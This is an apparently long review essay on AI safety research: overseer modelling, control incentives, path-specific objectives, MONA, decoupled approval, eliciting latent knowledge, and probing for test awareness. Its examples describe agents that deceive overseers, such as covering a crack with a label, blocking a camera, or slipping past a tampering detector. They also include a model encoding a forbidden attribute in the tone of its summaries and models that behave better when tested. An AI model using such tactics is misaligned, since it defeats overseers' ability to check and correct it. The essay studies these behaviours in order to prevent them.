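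### Predicting a supervisor takes both

All these studies test models on one kind of problem at a time, such as a question about a rubber duck, which needs no theory of mind, or one about winning a competition, which needs almost no physics. Predicting an overseer takes both physical and social reasoning. To predict which button the supervisor will press, a model has to work out where the crate is, whether a box blocks the camera's view of it, what she will conclude from the picture, and whether that meets her standards.

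Han and colleagues argue that models develop separate neurons for minds and matter because some problems require reasoning about both. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective story, for example, may require working out both a suspect's motive and the path of a bullet. If the same neurons handled both, the two calculations could interfere, and learning more about one subject could disrupt what the model had already learned about the other. Nothing in training penalises a model for using more neurons, so the separation can't be a way to save energy, as it might be in a brain.

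The argument is plausible, but it doesn't require the two calculations to be independent. In the storeroom they aren't, because the supervisor's conclusion depends on what the camera shows. The small transformers that stored separate processes in separate directions did so most cleanly when each process could be updated without information about the others. A language model might have neurons for physics and neurons for people and still need a place where the results of one feed into the other.

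Ablation on problems that require both physical and social reasoning would not be enough to show whether a model uses different parts for each. Suppose a model uses entirely separate neurons to work out what the camera shows and how the supervisor will react. It gets each step right 90% of the time and needs both for the right answer, so it succeeds 81% of the time. If ablating its physical neurons lowers accuracy on the first step to 74%, success falls to 67%. If ablating its social neurons lowers accuracy on the second step to 82%, success falls to 74%. Both ablations reduce success even though the two steps share no neurons.

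Interchange interventions would be more informative. Researchers could write two stories that differ only in whether the screen in front of shelf B is glass or wood, and ask the model what the supervisor believes is behind it. They would copy the activity of the physical neurons from the glass story into the wooden one. If those neurons process the screen's material and pass on the result, the model should answer as if she could see through the screen, while its description of her standards should stay the same. They could then copy the social neurons' activity from a story with a stricter supervisor, which should change the predicted verdict but not the crate's position.

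A model that passed both tests might still store the two kinds of fact in the same place. Its physical neurons could compute that the crate is on shelf B, its social neurons could compute that she believes it is on shelf A, and both could write their results into the same value slot. An engineer could then disrupt the model's reasoning about her, but would still have trouble editing the belief it attributes to her.

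## What could a planner do with a separate model of its overseer?

Suppose a robot's planner has one model of the crates and a cleanly separate model of its supervisor. The supervisor has seen a crack in one crate. The robot can try to repair the crack, which works 70% of the time, or cover it with a large label, which makes the crate look sound on camera 95% of the time. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The supervisor approves a crate if she believes it is sound, so a planner that maximises approval will use the label. A more accurate model of her will only help the planner find more tricks like this.

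With the split, the planner could also use its model of the overseer to work out what she wants from a crate, but get no credit for approval it gains by changing her mind. To set this up, the designer has to specify which of the robot's effects count.

### Causal influence diagrams and control incentives

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes it as a causal network with two extra kinds of node: decisions, where the agent chooses an action based on what it observes, and utilities, on which the agent is scored. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. In the storeroom, arrows run from the robot's action to the crate and label, and from these to the camera picture. Another arrow runs from the picture to the supervisor's belief. Arrows then run from her belief and standards to her approval, which is the utility.

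Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define a control incentive, the situation in which an agent could gain reward by influencing a given variable. Let U be the agent's total utility. Let U(Xₐ) be its utility if the variable X took the value it would have had under some other action a, while the agent's real action affected everything else as usual. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

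E[U(Xₐ)] ≠ E[U]

In the example, the optimal action is the label, which gets approval with probability 0.95. If we keep the label but give the supervisor the belief she would have had had the robot done nothing, the probability falls to 0, so there is a control incentive on her belief.

The diagram alone can rule such incentives out. A control incentive on X is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. If there is a chain, some set of numbers would create the incentive, but the real numbers might not. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses diagrams only to show that an incentive is absent.

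The agent must also be able to affect the variable. Decision theorists had earlier asked how much a decision maker should pay an imaginary wizard to control an uncertain quantity. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) argues that incentives should predict behaviour and therefore cover only what the agent can influence. A system that recommends posts might get more clicks if its users had started with different opinions, but it has a control incentive only on the opinions they form after seeing its posts.

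An incentive is a property of optimal policies, while an intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same test on the diagram applies to both, so removing the chain of arrows rules out the intention as well as the incentive.

### Path-specific objectives

A designer could try to penalise the robot for hiding cracks, but would have to think of every other trick too. For something like a person's political beliefs, the designer would also have to decide which beliefs to reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) instead proposes removing any incentive to influence such things.

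They call such things delicate state, because a reward for them is hard to write and deliberate influence on them can easily do harm. People's political views, for example, have no agreed ranking from good to bad. A trading system's designers may know what market price they would like, but rewarding the system for moving the price could be illegal. And a penalty for rewriting the reward program is useless if the rewritten program no longer applies it.

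Their method scores each action as though the delicate state, Z, had developed the way it would have after a default action, ā:

score(a) = E[U(a, π, Z_ā)]

Here π is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards. An ordinary planner would use Zₐ, the delicate state that results from the action. In the diagram, the change deletes every arrow into Z from the agent's action or from anything the action affects. No chain of arrows then runs from the action through Z to the utility, so the agent has no control incentive on Z. The agent can respond to changes in Z. It also has no reason to hold Z constant, and it may change Z by accident.

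Designers can choose the default in three ways:

- With a policy baseline, they simulate a default policy that they trust and see how Z develops under it. This is the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.
- With a state baseline, they use a rule for how Z usually develops.
- With a fixed state, they leave Z at its present value, which is reasonable if they expect little change.

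In every case, the default must not depend on the action that the agent is considering, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

### Pushing someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long way earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and trying it while they are there achieves nothing. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns 0 and clears the short way.

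An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. If we count the harm to the person as −11, the total is −1. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as though the person were still on the path. Barging then gains nothing. The short way is worth 0 and the long way is worth 1, so the agent takes the long way, and its total is 1 whether or not we count the harm.

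If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. In another test, the agent acted at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes barged by mistake. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the harm. An agent that refused to use the short way even after such accidents would have had a lower average after subtracting the harm.

### A recommender with no reason to change tastes

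They also tried the method in a simulation of content recommendation that David Krueger and others built for an earlier study. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks choose which articles to show, and users who click become more likely to return. Users also become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful, which favours networks that make their users' tastes more predictable.

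The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because earning loyalty through good recommendations is acceptable. When they compared the networks' success, they replaced the users' current preferences with default ones. They tried all three kinds of default. For the policy baseline, they used a recommender that picks articles at random.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, all three defaults reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, and the policy baseline reduced it slightly more than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training time increased by less than 15%.

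But preferences still drifted somewhat even with a completely random recommender, because users in the simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift because it keeps showing people the same topics. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. The simulated users' preferences weren't stable in this sense. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

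### Why the human component needs dividing again

The obvious approach to the cracked crate example is to treat the whole human component as delicate, with doing nothing as the default. This removes the robot's reason to deceive the supervisor, but also its reason to repair the crate. If the robot did nothing, she would still believe the crate is cracked and would reject it. With her belief fixed there, the repair and the label both score 0.

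Holding only her standards fixed doesn't help. If her belief can still respond to the picture, the repair still scores 0.7 and the label 0.95. The planner has to bypass her belief and apply her usual standards directly to the crate's true state. The repair then scores 0.7 and the label 0, because the crate under the label is still cracked.

So the designer has to divide the human component into standards and beliefs, and treat them differently. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues similarly distinguish, for reward systems in general, between tampering with the function that computes an agent's reward and tampering with the information that function receives. Changing the supervisor's standards is like the first, and the label is like the second. One of their examples of the second is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

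One of their remedies for the second kind is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from raw observations. The robot would apply the supervisor's standards to its own estimate of the crate's condition. That estimate would still include the crack after the robot stuck a label over it, so the trick would earn no reward.

But the designer must then be able to read the robot's estimate. One model might store 90% confidence that a crate is sound as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first would encourage the opposite behaviour in the second. So the method needs both the environment component and the human component to be readable.

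Learning her standards separately is also difficult. If she trusted misleading labels in some of the recordings, a network trained on her past approvals might learn that she wants crates that look sound. The designer would need to know what she believed each time, or use only cases where she was right.

### Earlier proposals with the same structure

The basic idea is older. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) formalises Chris Olah's suggestion that a system could maximise its reward signal while ignoring any effect of changing the program that computes that signal. Farquhar and colleagues show that several later proposals also amount to choosing a default for some delicate state.

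A frozen preference model uses a fixed state of the user as the default. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, instead of for real clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing users' opinions, because the model's predictions stay the same. The model has to predict what the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts, so the researchers suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

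With counterfactual rewards, an agent is scored by the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a baseline policy. In a small grid world described by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, an agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds. Visiting the user corrects it, but the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent sets the function to reward both and collects everything. For the counterfactual agent, the baseline is a safe policy of walking to the user and staying there. That policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so the agent collects diamonds. However, such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy.

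*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a less obviously related method, decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. In effect, the default policy is the agent's own policy, sampled a second time.

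Suppose an agent is equally likely to work honestly or to tamper with its ratings. The supervisor would rate honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating she enters. If the agent asks her to rate the action it takes, tampering gets 10 and honest work gets 1. If it draws the action it asks about independently of the action it takes, the extra 10 is added half the time, whichever action it asks about. Honest work then averages 6 and tampering 5, so the agent learns to work honestly.

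Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The positions of some movable blocks determine the feedback, so an agent can tamper with it by pushing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes. Learning from approval of single actions reduced this to 18%, and decoupling the approval reduced it to 6%, the same as for an agent trained with feedback it couldn't affect. Adding a penalty from a tampering detector to ordinary training didn't help. That agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed, and it tampered in 84% of episodes.

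The proof for decoupled approval assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, but people are often easier to influence on one subject than on all subjects. If the robot persuaded its supervisor that labels are as good as repairs, her ratings would rise only for labels, and the proof's guarantee would no longer hold.

### What the method takes for granted

All of these methods start from an existing diagram. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in real settings it is often unclear "how to carve up reality", and that beliefs are hard to observe. The test for incentives can also give different results for different diagrams of the same system. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) applies the test to the learning system that counts as two agents in a detailed model and as one in a coarser model. Under the test, neither agent in the detailed model has an incentive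 to manipulate the state of the world, but the whole system in the coarser model does.

The planner also needs a causal model. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) explains that predicting what follows an action differs from predicting its effect. If the robot has repaired only slightly damaged crates, approval will usually have followed its repairs, partly because the damage was slight. A model that learned this pattern would overestimate how much repairing a badly cracked crate increases the chance of approval. *Math for AI safety* describes a somewhat reassuring theorem by Richens and Everitt. Under certain conditions, an agent that keeps performing nearly optimally after each local change to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. But the theorem takes those variables as given, so it doesn't show how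 to divide them between the environment and the overseer.

A more basic difficulty is that experiments cannot generally determine a path-specific score over several steps. The score combines the crate as it would be after one action with the supervisor's mind as it would be after another, and no single run contains both. Suppose a crate turns out well half the time if the robot acts, and the supervisor ends up satisfied half the time if the robot does nothing. If reward requires both outcomes, the score depends on how often they would coincide. Experiments can measure how often each occurs, but not this overlap, so the score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

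This problem doesn't arise for effects within one step, because the model treats the chance events that affect the crate as independent of those that affect her mind, so the score is 0.25. Over several steps, the crate's condition after the first step affects both the later crate and her later beliefs, so the same chance events affect the score through both. A simulator can still calculate the score by running both actions with the same random numbers, but the result depends on assumptions that no experiment can check. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even a rough estimate removes the incentive, as long as the default doesn't depend on the action. A poor estimate may still lead the agent to choose badly.

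Leakage between modules can restore the incentive to use the label. If the robot's estimate of whether a crate is sound gave the supervisor's belief a weight of 0.3, like the flawed location rule described earlier, the label would score 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.29, instead of 0. The repair would still score higher, at 0.7. But if a crate were so badly damaged that repairs worked only a quarter of the time, the planner would choose the label again.

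Side effects remain even if everything works. A path-specific robot has no reason either to block the supervisor's view or to keep it clear, so it will put its tools in front of the camera if that is the most convenient place. Farquhar and colleagues give a more serious case, in which the content that a person finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them.

The agent may also fail to prepare for events that affect it only through the channel it ignores. A commenter on Taylor's post considers a coin flip that affects only whether someone presses a shutdown button. A system that ignores the button will also ignore the coin, so it won't tidy up before a shutdown it could have predicted.

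### Penalising changes in preferences

Another approach is to predict how a system will change people and penalise the changes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) used records of what users saw and clicked to train a network to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then trained recommenders to choose items that users would value under three sets of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed with a random recommender.

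In simulation, an ordinary long-term recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, and the penalised one scored 5.28. On the sum of all three measures, the ordinary recommender scored 6.33 and the penalised one 16.05, which is unsurprising because the penalised recommender was trained on that sum. More encouragingly, the penalised recommender still scored higher, 15.52 against 3.36, when the researchers trained both recommenders on the learned model of users and then tested them on the simulated users.

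Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty gives the system a reason to avoid accidental changes, but it can also discourage harmless or welcome ones. It still requires a separate representation of preferences, which the researchers obtained by assuming they knew how preferences lead to choices.

Designers also have to decide which of a person's preferences to judge by when those preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible answers. It places the path-specific approach among methods that judge each moment by the preferences the person would have had without the system. In one of its examples, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he tried it. The assistant that best serves his existing ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him at it, although this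 makes him miserable. The assistant ignores any benefit from changing his preferences, but it changes them anyway because they change along with his career.

Using a fixed state can also lock in bad preferences. If a recommender treats a user's preferences as fixed after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he loses interest. In the storeroom, a robot that copied the supervisor's standards during a careless week would keep meeting those standards after she became more careful.

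Carroll, Foote and colleagues find that all eight answers either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their own cautious proposal allows only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing, and in some of their examples only doing nothing qualifies.

### Limiting manipulation without a split

Designers can also limit manipulation by restricting how far ahead a system's training rewards it for planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer. (The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".) In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

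r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing its results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

The MONA paper proves that a MONA agent has control incentives only on the current state and the current step's rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also creates incentives on all later states and rewards. Under MONA, a robot would gain nothing by turning the camera to the wall now so that its overseer misses what it does next. MONA needs no separate model of the overseer for this, because it ignores all later effects, whether on people or on crates.

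One of their experiments resembles the storeroom example. An agent in a grid world earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and the task ends when a camera detects the block going in. With a long planning horizon, the agent learns to obstruct the camera's view with one block and then push both into the hole for a double reward. With MONA, it pushes in one block as intended.

In another experiment, a language model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and then approve or reject each one from its summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it made the same finances sound fine for a Welsh applicant but worrying for an English one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and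 its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without the nationality.

The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that as approval depends more on results, MONA may gradually turn back into ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent would find anything like AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake. They did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025.

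MONA also doesn't stop an agent from misleading its overseer within a single step. The supervisor will reject the robot's proposal to put a label over the crack if she rates the proposal itself, but if she rates the picture she sees afterwards, the label still gets the better rating. Ratings of single responses can reward this kind of influence in practice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a preference model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer, using 360 prompts designed to draw out responses that could weaken a user's control over their own decisions, such as ones that make a value judgement for the user instead of helping them reach their own. The preference model didn't strongly favour such responses, but it sometimes ranked them above alternatives that lacked the problem.

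## Can a language model's picture of its user or overseer be read and changed today?

Designers can't yet assume that a language model has a separate human component, but they can try to read and edit whatever it represents about people. They might want to find out what information the model contains when its answer only repeats its overseer's beliefs. They might also want to correct a mistaken representation of its user, or check whether it behaves well only because it represents the situation as a test. Any such edit can accidentally change other things, so a careful experiment compares it with an equally large change in a random direction and checks that the model can still answer ordinary factual questions.

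### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes a planned series of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People judge which forecasts look good, and the system carries out the corresponding plans. The forecast would also look good for a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must contain the information that the camera no longer shows the real room. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting this kind of information out of a network.

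An obvious method is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal activity. People supply the answers for simple cases where they are sure what happened, hoping that the reporter will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right, so the training data can't distinguish them. They differ when a thief has tampered with the camera to hide the theft, because the simulator then answers that the diamond is safe. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

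The storeroom robot's label creates the same problem. A reporter trained on the supervisor's answers might learn to report either whether a crate is cracked or whether she would think so from the picture.

### Why a split would help, and what it would leave unsolved

The human simulator needs the camera picture and a model of how people interpret pictures. If the predictor stored z apart from s, designers could let the reporter read only s. The simulator would then be harder to learn, because the reporter couldn't use the predictor's model of the overseer. But the reporter could still learn its own model of human judgement from its training answers, all of which people supplied. It could also compute the picture from s, since the picture depends only on s in the formula for the split.

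Designers might also try to stop the reporter from using the predictor's picture of the overseer. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, such as the final video. Their counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera perfectly and only later decides whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the thief may still take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early could learn to answer as soon as it is clear what people will believe.

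Even a reporter that used only physical facts would have to translate them into human concepts. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The predictor might instead store what is at each point in space, or use concepts that people don't have. The translation becomes more complex as the predictor gets bigger and stranger, while a simulation of human judgement stays the same size, so a penalty on complexity could favour a reporter that simulates human judgement.

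The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest that drew 197 proposed solutions, some of which came close to a split. One group of proposals would penalise a reporter if its internal activity helped another network predict human behaviour. This fails if the reporter contains a human simulator in a scrambled form that other networks can't use. Another group would compress the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer questions but discarding whatever reveals what people will believe. But the most efficient compression might itself simulate a person, work out what that person would conclude, and store only that conclusion.

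These are worst-case arguments, which count a method as a failure if it fails for any network that could plausibly exist. The Alignment Research Center isn't sure that the compression in its counterexample would be feasible to compute, and expects that a practical compressor would use something like direct translation in some places. Experiments can test whether ordinary networks keep the truth in a readable form when their answers are false.

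### Alice, Bob and quirky models

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give right answers when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and systematically wrong ones when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, Bob's sums have a first digit that is one too high, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68. They trained 8 base models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

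The researchers trained probes on prompts about Alice and tested them on prompts about Bob. On Alice's prompts, the right answer matched the model's output, so a probe could learn to read either one. On Bob's prompts, the two differed. Probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer, while probes on later layers were less predictable.

They measured the probes with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5. To show how much of the truth a probe recovered, they used

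share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts.

A designer would have trustworthy answers only for easy questions, which makes the problem harder. So in the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor averaged an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, reaching about 0.79. Methods that don't use truth labels did worse, recovering 54%. One of them recovered only 15% when the researchers trained it on all the examples, including Bob's.

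Mallen and colleagues also compared their probes with probes with random weights. Some random probes separated true from false fairly well once the researchers had chosen which end of the scale meant "true", so a good score on one task is weaker evidence than it seems.

The experiment shows that a network can represent the right answer even when it outputs a wrong one. It doesn't show that probes find direct translators. The researchers knew every correct answer, so a probe that had learned what a careful person would conclude would have scored just as well as one that had learned the truth. The training also changed the models only slightly, so their original knowledge may have been easier to find than it would be in a model that had learned from the start to please an overseer.

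A detector that only warns an overseer not to trust an answer may be easier to build than a reporter that supplies the right one. To build such a detector, the researchers recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how unusual the pattern was on other questions. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, although it had seen no examples of Bob.

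### Models that keep secrets

Later studies have used models with more specific secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. The researchers could recover it both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

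A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), includes a model that is closer to a human component. It was trained to answer as if it knew that the user was a woman, but to deny knowing this when asked. Another language model acted as an auditor and tried to guess the secret with help from various techniques. In every setting, the most effective techniques gave the audited model the opening words of a reply and let it continue. These techniques needed no access to the network's internal activity, so reading that activity isn't always the most effective way to learn what a model's picture of its user contains.

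*MechELK* (2026) locates activity inside a model that seems to carry a fact, intervenes to check that the link isn't a coincidence, and then strengthens that activity so that the fact appears in the answer. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal the model's knowledge. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, which an outside decoder has to learn to interpret. But it is still a kind of reporter, and if people can train it only on cases they understand, it may learn to give the answers they expect.

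### A dashboard for the user model

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied how a chatbot represents its user. They were concerned about sycophancy, in which a system tells users what they seem to want to hear, and about worse answers for users who appear less educated. They looked for estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023.

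Real conversations with these labels weren't available, so the researchers generated 13,900 conversations by having language models play users with known traits. They then trained two kinds of linear probe. For reading probes, they added a sentence in which the chatbot begins to state the user's trait, and recorded the activity at that sentence's last word. For control probes, they recorded the activity at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot answers.

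To change the user model, they pushed the activity along a probe's direction in ten of the middle and later layers. For each trait, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated one answer with the trait pushed each way, for example towards an older adult and towards an adolescent. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to its edit. The results, in percent, were:

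| Trait | Reading probe, accuracy | Reading probe, successful edits | Control probe, accuracy | Control probe, successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98 | 90 | 96 | 100 |
| Gender | 94 | 80 | 91 | 93 |
| Education | 96 | 87 | 93 | 100 |
| Socioeconomic status | 97 | 93 | 95 | 97 |

The probes that read a trait best were consistently worse at changing it, even though the edits were the same size. Here too, reading and changing a trait need different directions. The edits clearly affected the answers, but the test compared two opposite edits, so it doesn't measure how much an arbitrary edit would change them.

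It also doesn't measure whether anything else changed, and in at least one case something did. The chatbot first told a user that both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii were available. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. Editing the human component had changed a statement about the world. The model may still have held the correct information and not reported it, as when a router selects a person's belief over the facts, but a user would have received a false answer either way.

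Chen and colleagues built the probes into a dashboard that showed the chatbot's estimates of the user during a conversation and let the user correct them. Nineteen people tried it, mostly students and researchers with backgrounds in science or technology. They liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. Seeing the estimates is useful even if the edits have side effects, because a user who notices a wrong estimate can at least be suspicious of the answer.

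### When a view of the user blocks the facts

The chatbot's picture of a user's intentions can affect its factual answers too. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered them all correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing.

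They traced the drop to the model's attention heads. Some features (directions in the network's activity that each tend to stand for one concept) respond to harm. These interact with a feature involved in refusing requests, and together they stop certain heads from picking up the right answer. Turning down the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. So the model still had most of the information it needed to answer, but its picture of the user had blocked the use of that information.

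This edit is more targeted than changing a user's status, and the facts came back instead of disappearing. But an engineer would also need to know how the same edit affects the model's responses to requests it should refuse. Goel and colleagues present these findings as preliminary.

### Translating activity into words

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to read a model's internal activity without choosing the topic in advance. One language model turns an activity vector into a written description. A second one sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for a small error:

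error = ‖original vector − rebuilt vector‖²

A description that leaves out important information makes the vector harder to rebuild. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors.

The method revealed a false belief about users in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In all five conversations examined, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply long before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have concluded from slight and misleading cues that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to the source of the belief, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. Finding the source is better than having to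 suppress the belief in every conversation.

The descriptions also contain many false details. A description of text about Korean historical records might name a source that the text doesn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model believes. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that a description that mentions dogs while the model is reading a baking recipe is probably wrong, but nobody can rule out that the network represented something about dogs.

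### Editing what the overseer rewards

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used their method to edit a model's picture of how its work would be graded. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but added a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message) containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but when the formula was included, it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

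The written descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the original and edited text back into vectors, and took the difference. Adding this difference at one word in the system prompt made odd answers much more common. A random vector had less effect. Every answer was still a number.

This is one of the clearest edits to a model's picture of an overseer, because it has a random control and the answers stayed coherent. It also shows that the model could still tell odd numbers from even ones. But the edit may have only erased the information about the reward, not reversed the model's belief. Erasing it would also make odd answers more common, since the model always gave them without the formula. Asking for an even number instead could separate these explanations. A model with the reversed belief, that even numbers carry a penalty,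 should then often give odd ones, while a model that had lost the information should give an even number as asked.

The researchers say that the model's behaviour on this prompt is brittle. Another of their edits, meant to make the model end a rhyme with "mouse" instead of "rabbit", worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd phrases.

### Does good behaviour depend on being watched?

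A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Developers can check for this by steering the model's activity away from the belief that it is being tested and seeing whether it behaves worse. Here too, they need to compare the result with the effect of random pushes of the same size. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of tests, but in 10% when steered towards believing that it is in ordinary use. If random pushes also raise the rate to 10%, the increase is not evidence that the belief affected the model's behaviour. If the rate stays at 2% under random pushes, the model's good behaviour probably depended partly on believing it was being tested.

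Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied the first step, finding and changing the belief, in open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and others. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the model was talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They subtracted the average activity for one kind of prompt from the average for the other to get a direction for test awareness.

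In all six models, this direction distinguished benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions didn't do as well, so the separation isn't just a general property of the models' internal activity. But the benchmark questions and real messages also differed in topic, style and length, which could contribute to the separation. The matched pairs reduce this problem, but Heidari and colleagues cite a warning by Devbunova that probes of this kind can respond to a prompt's format rather than to what they are meant to detect.

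The models' statements about being tested were only weakly related to their internal activity. Another language model scored their answers from 0 (no sign of test awareness) to 3 (adapting to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. Across prompts, the correlation between this score and the internal measure never exceeded 0.19, which is about the same as for random directions.

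Steering towards the test side still raised the average score above the unsteered model's, by at most about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Effects on the larger Qwen model were irregular, and it sometimes produced no text at all when steered. Steering the other way had a smaller effect, which suggests that the direction matters and not just the strength, but the scores were already near zero and couldn't fall much.

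These results concern what the models said about tests. Heidari and colleagues took the steering prompts from an honesty benchmark but didn't score the answers for honesty, so the results can't show whether the models became less honest when they seemed less aware of a test. Heidari and colleagues do mention a finding by Hua and others that such interventions can make a test-aware model act more as it would in ordinary use.

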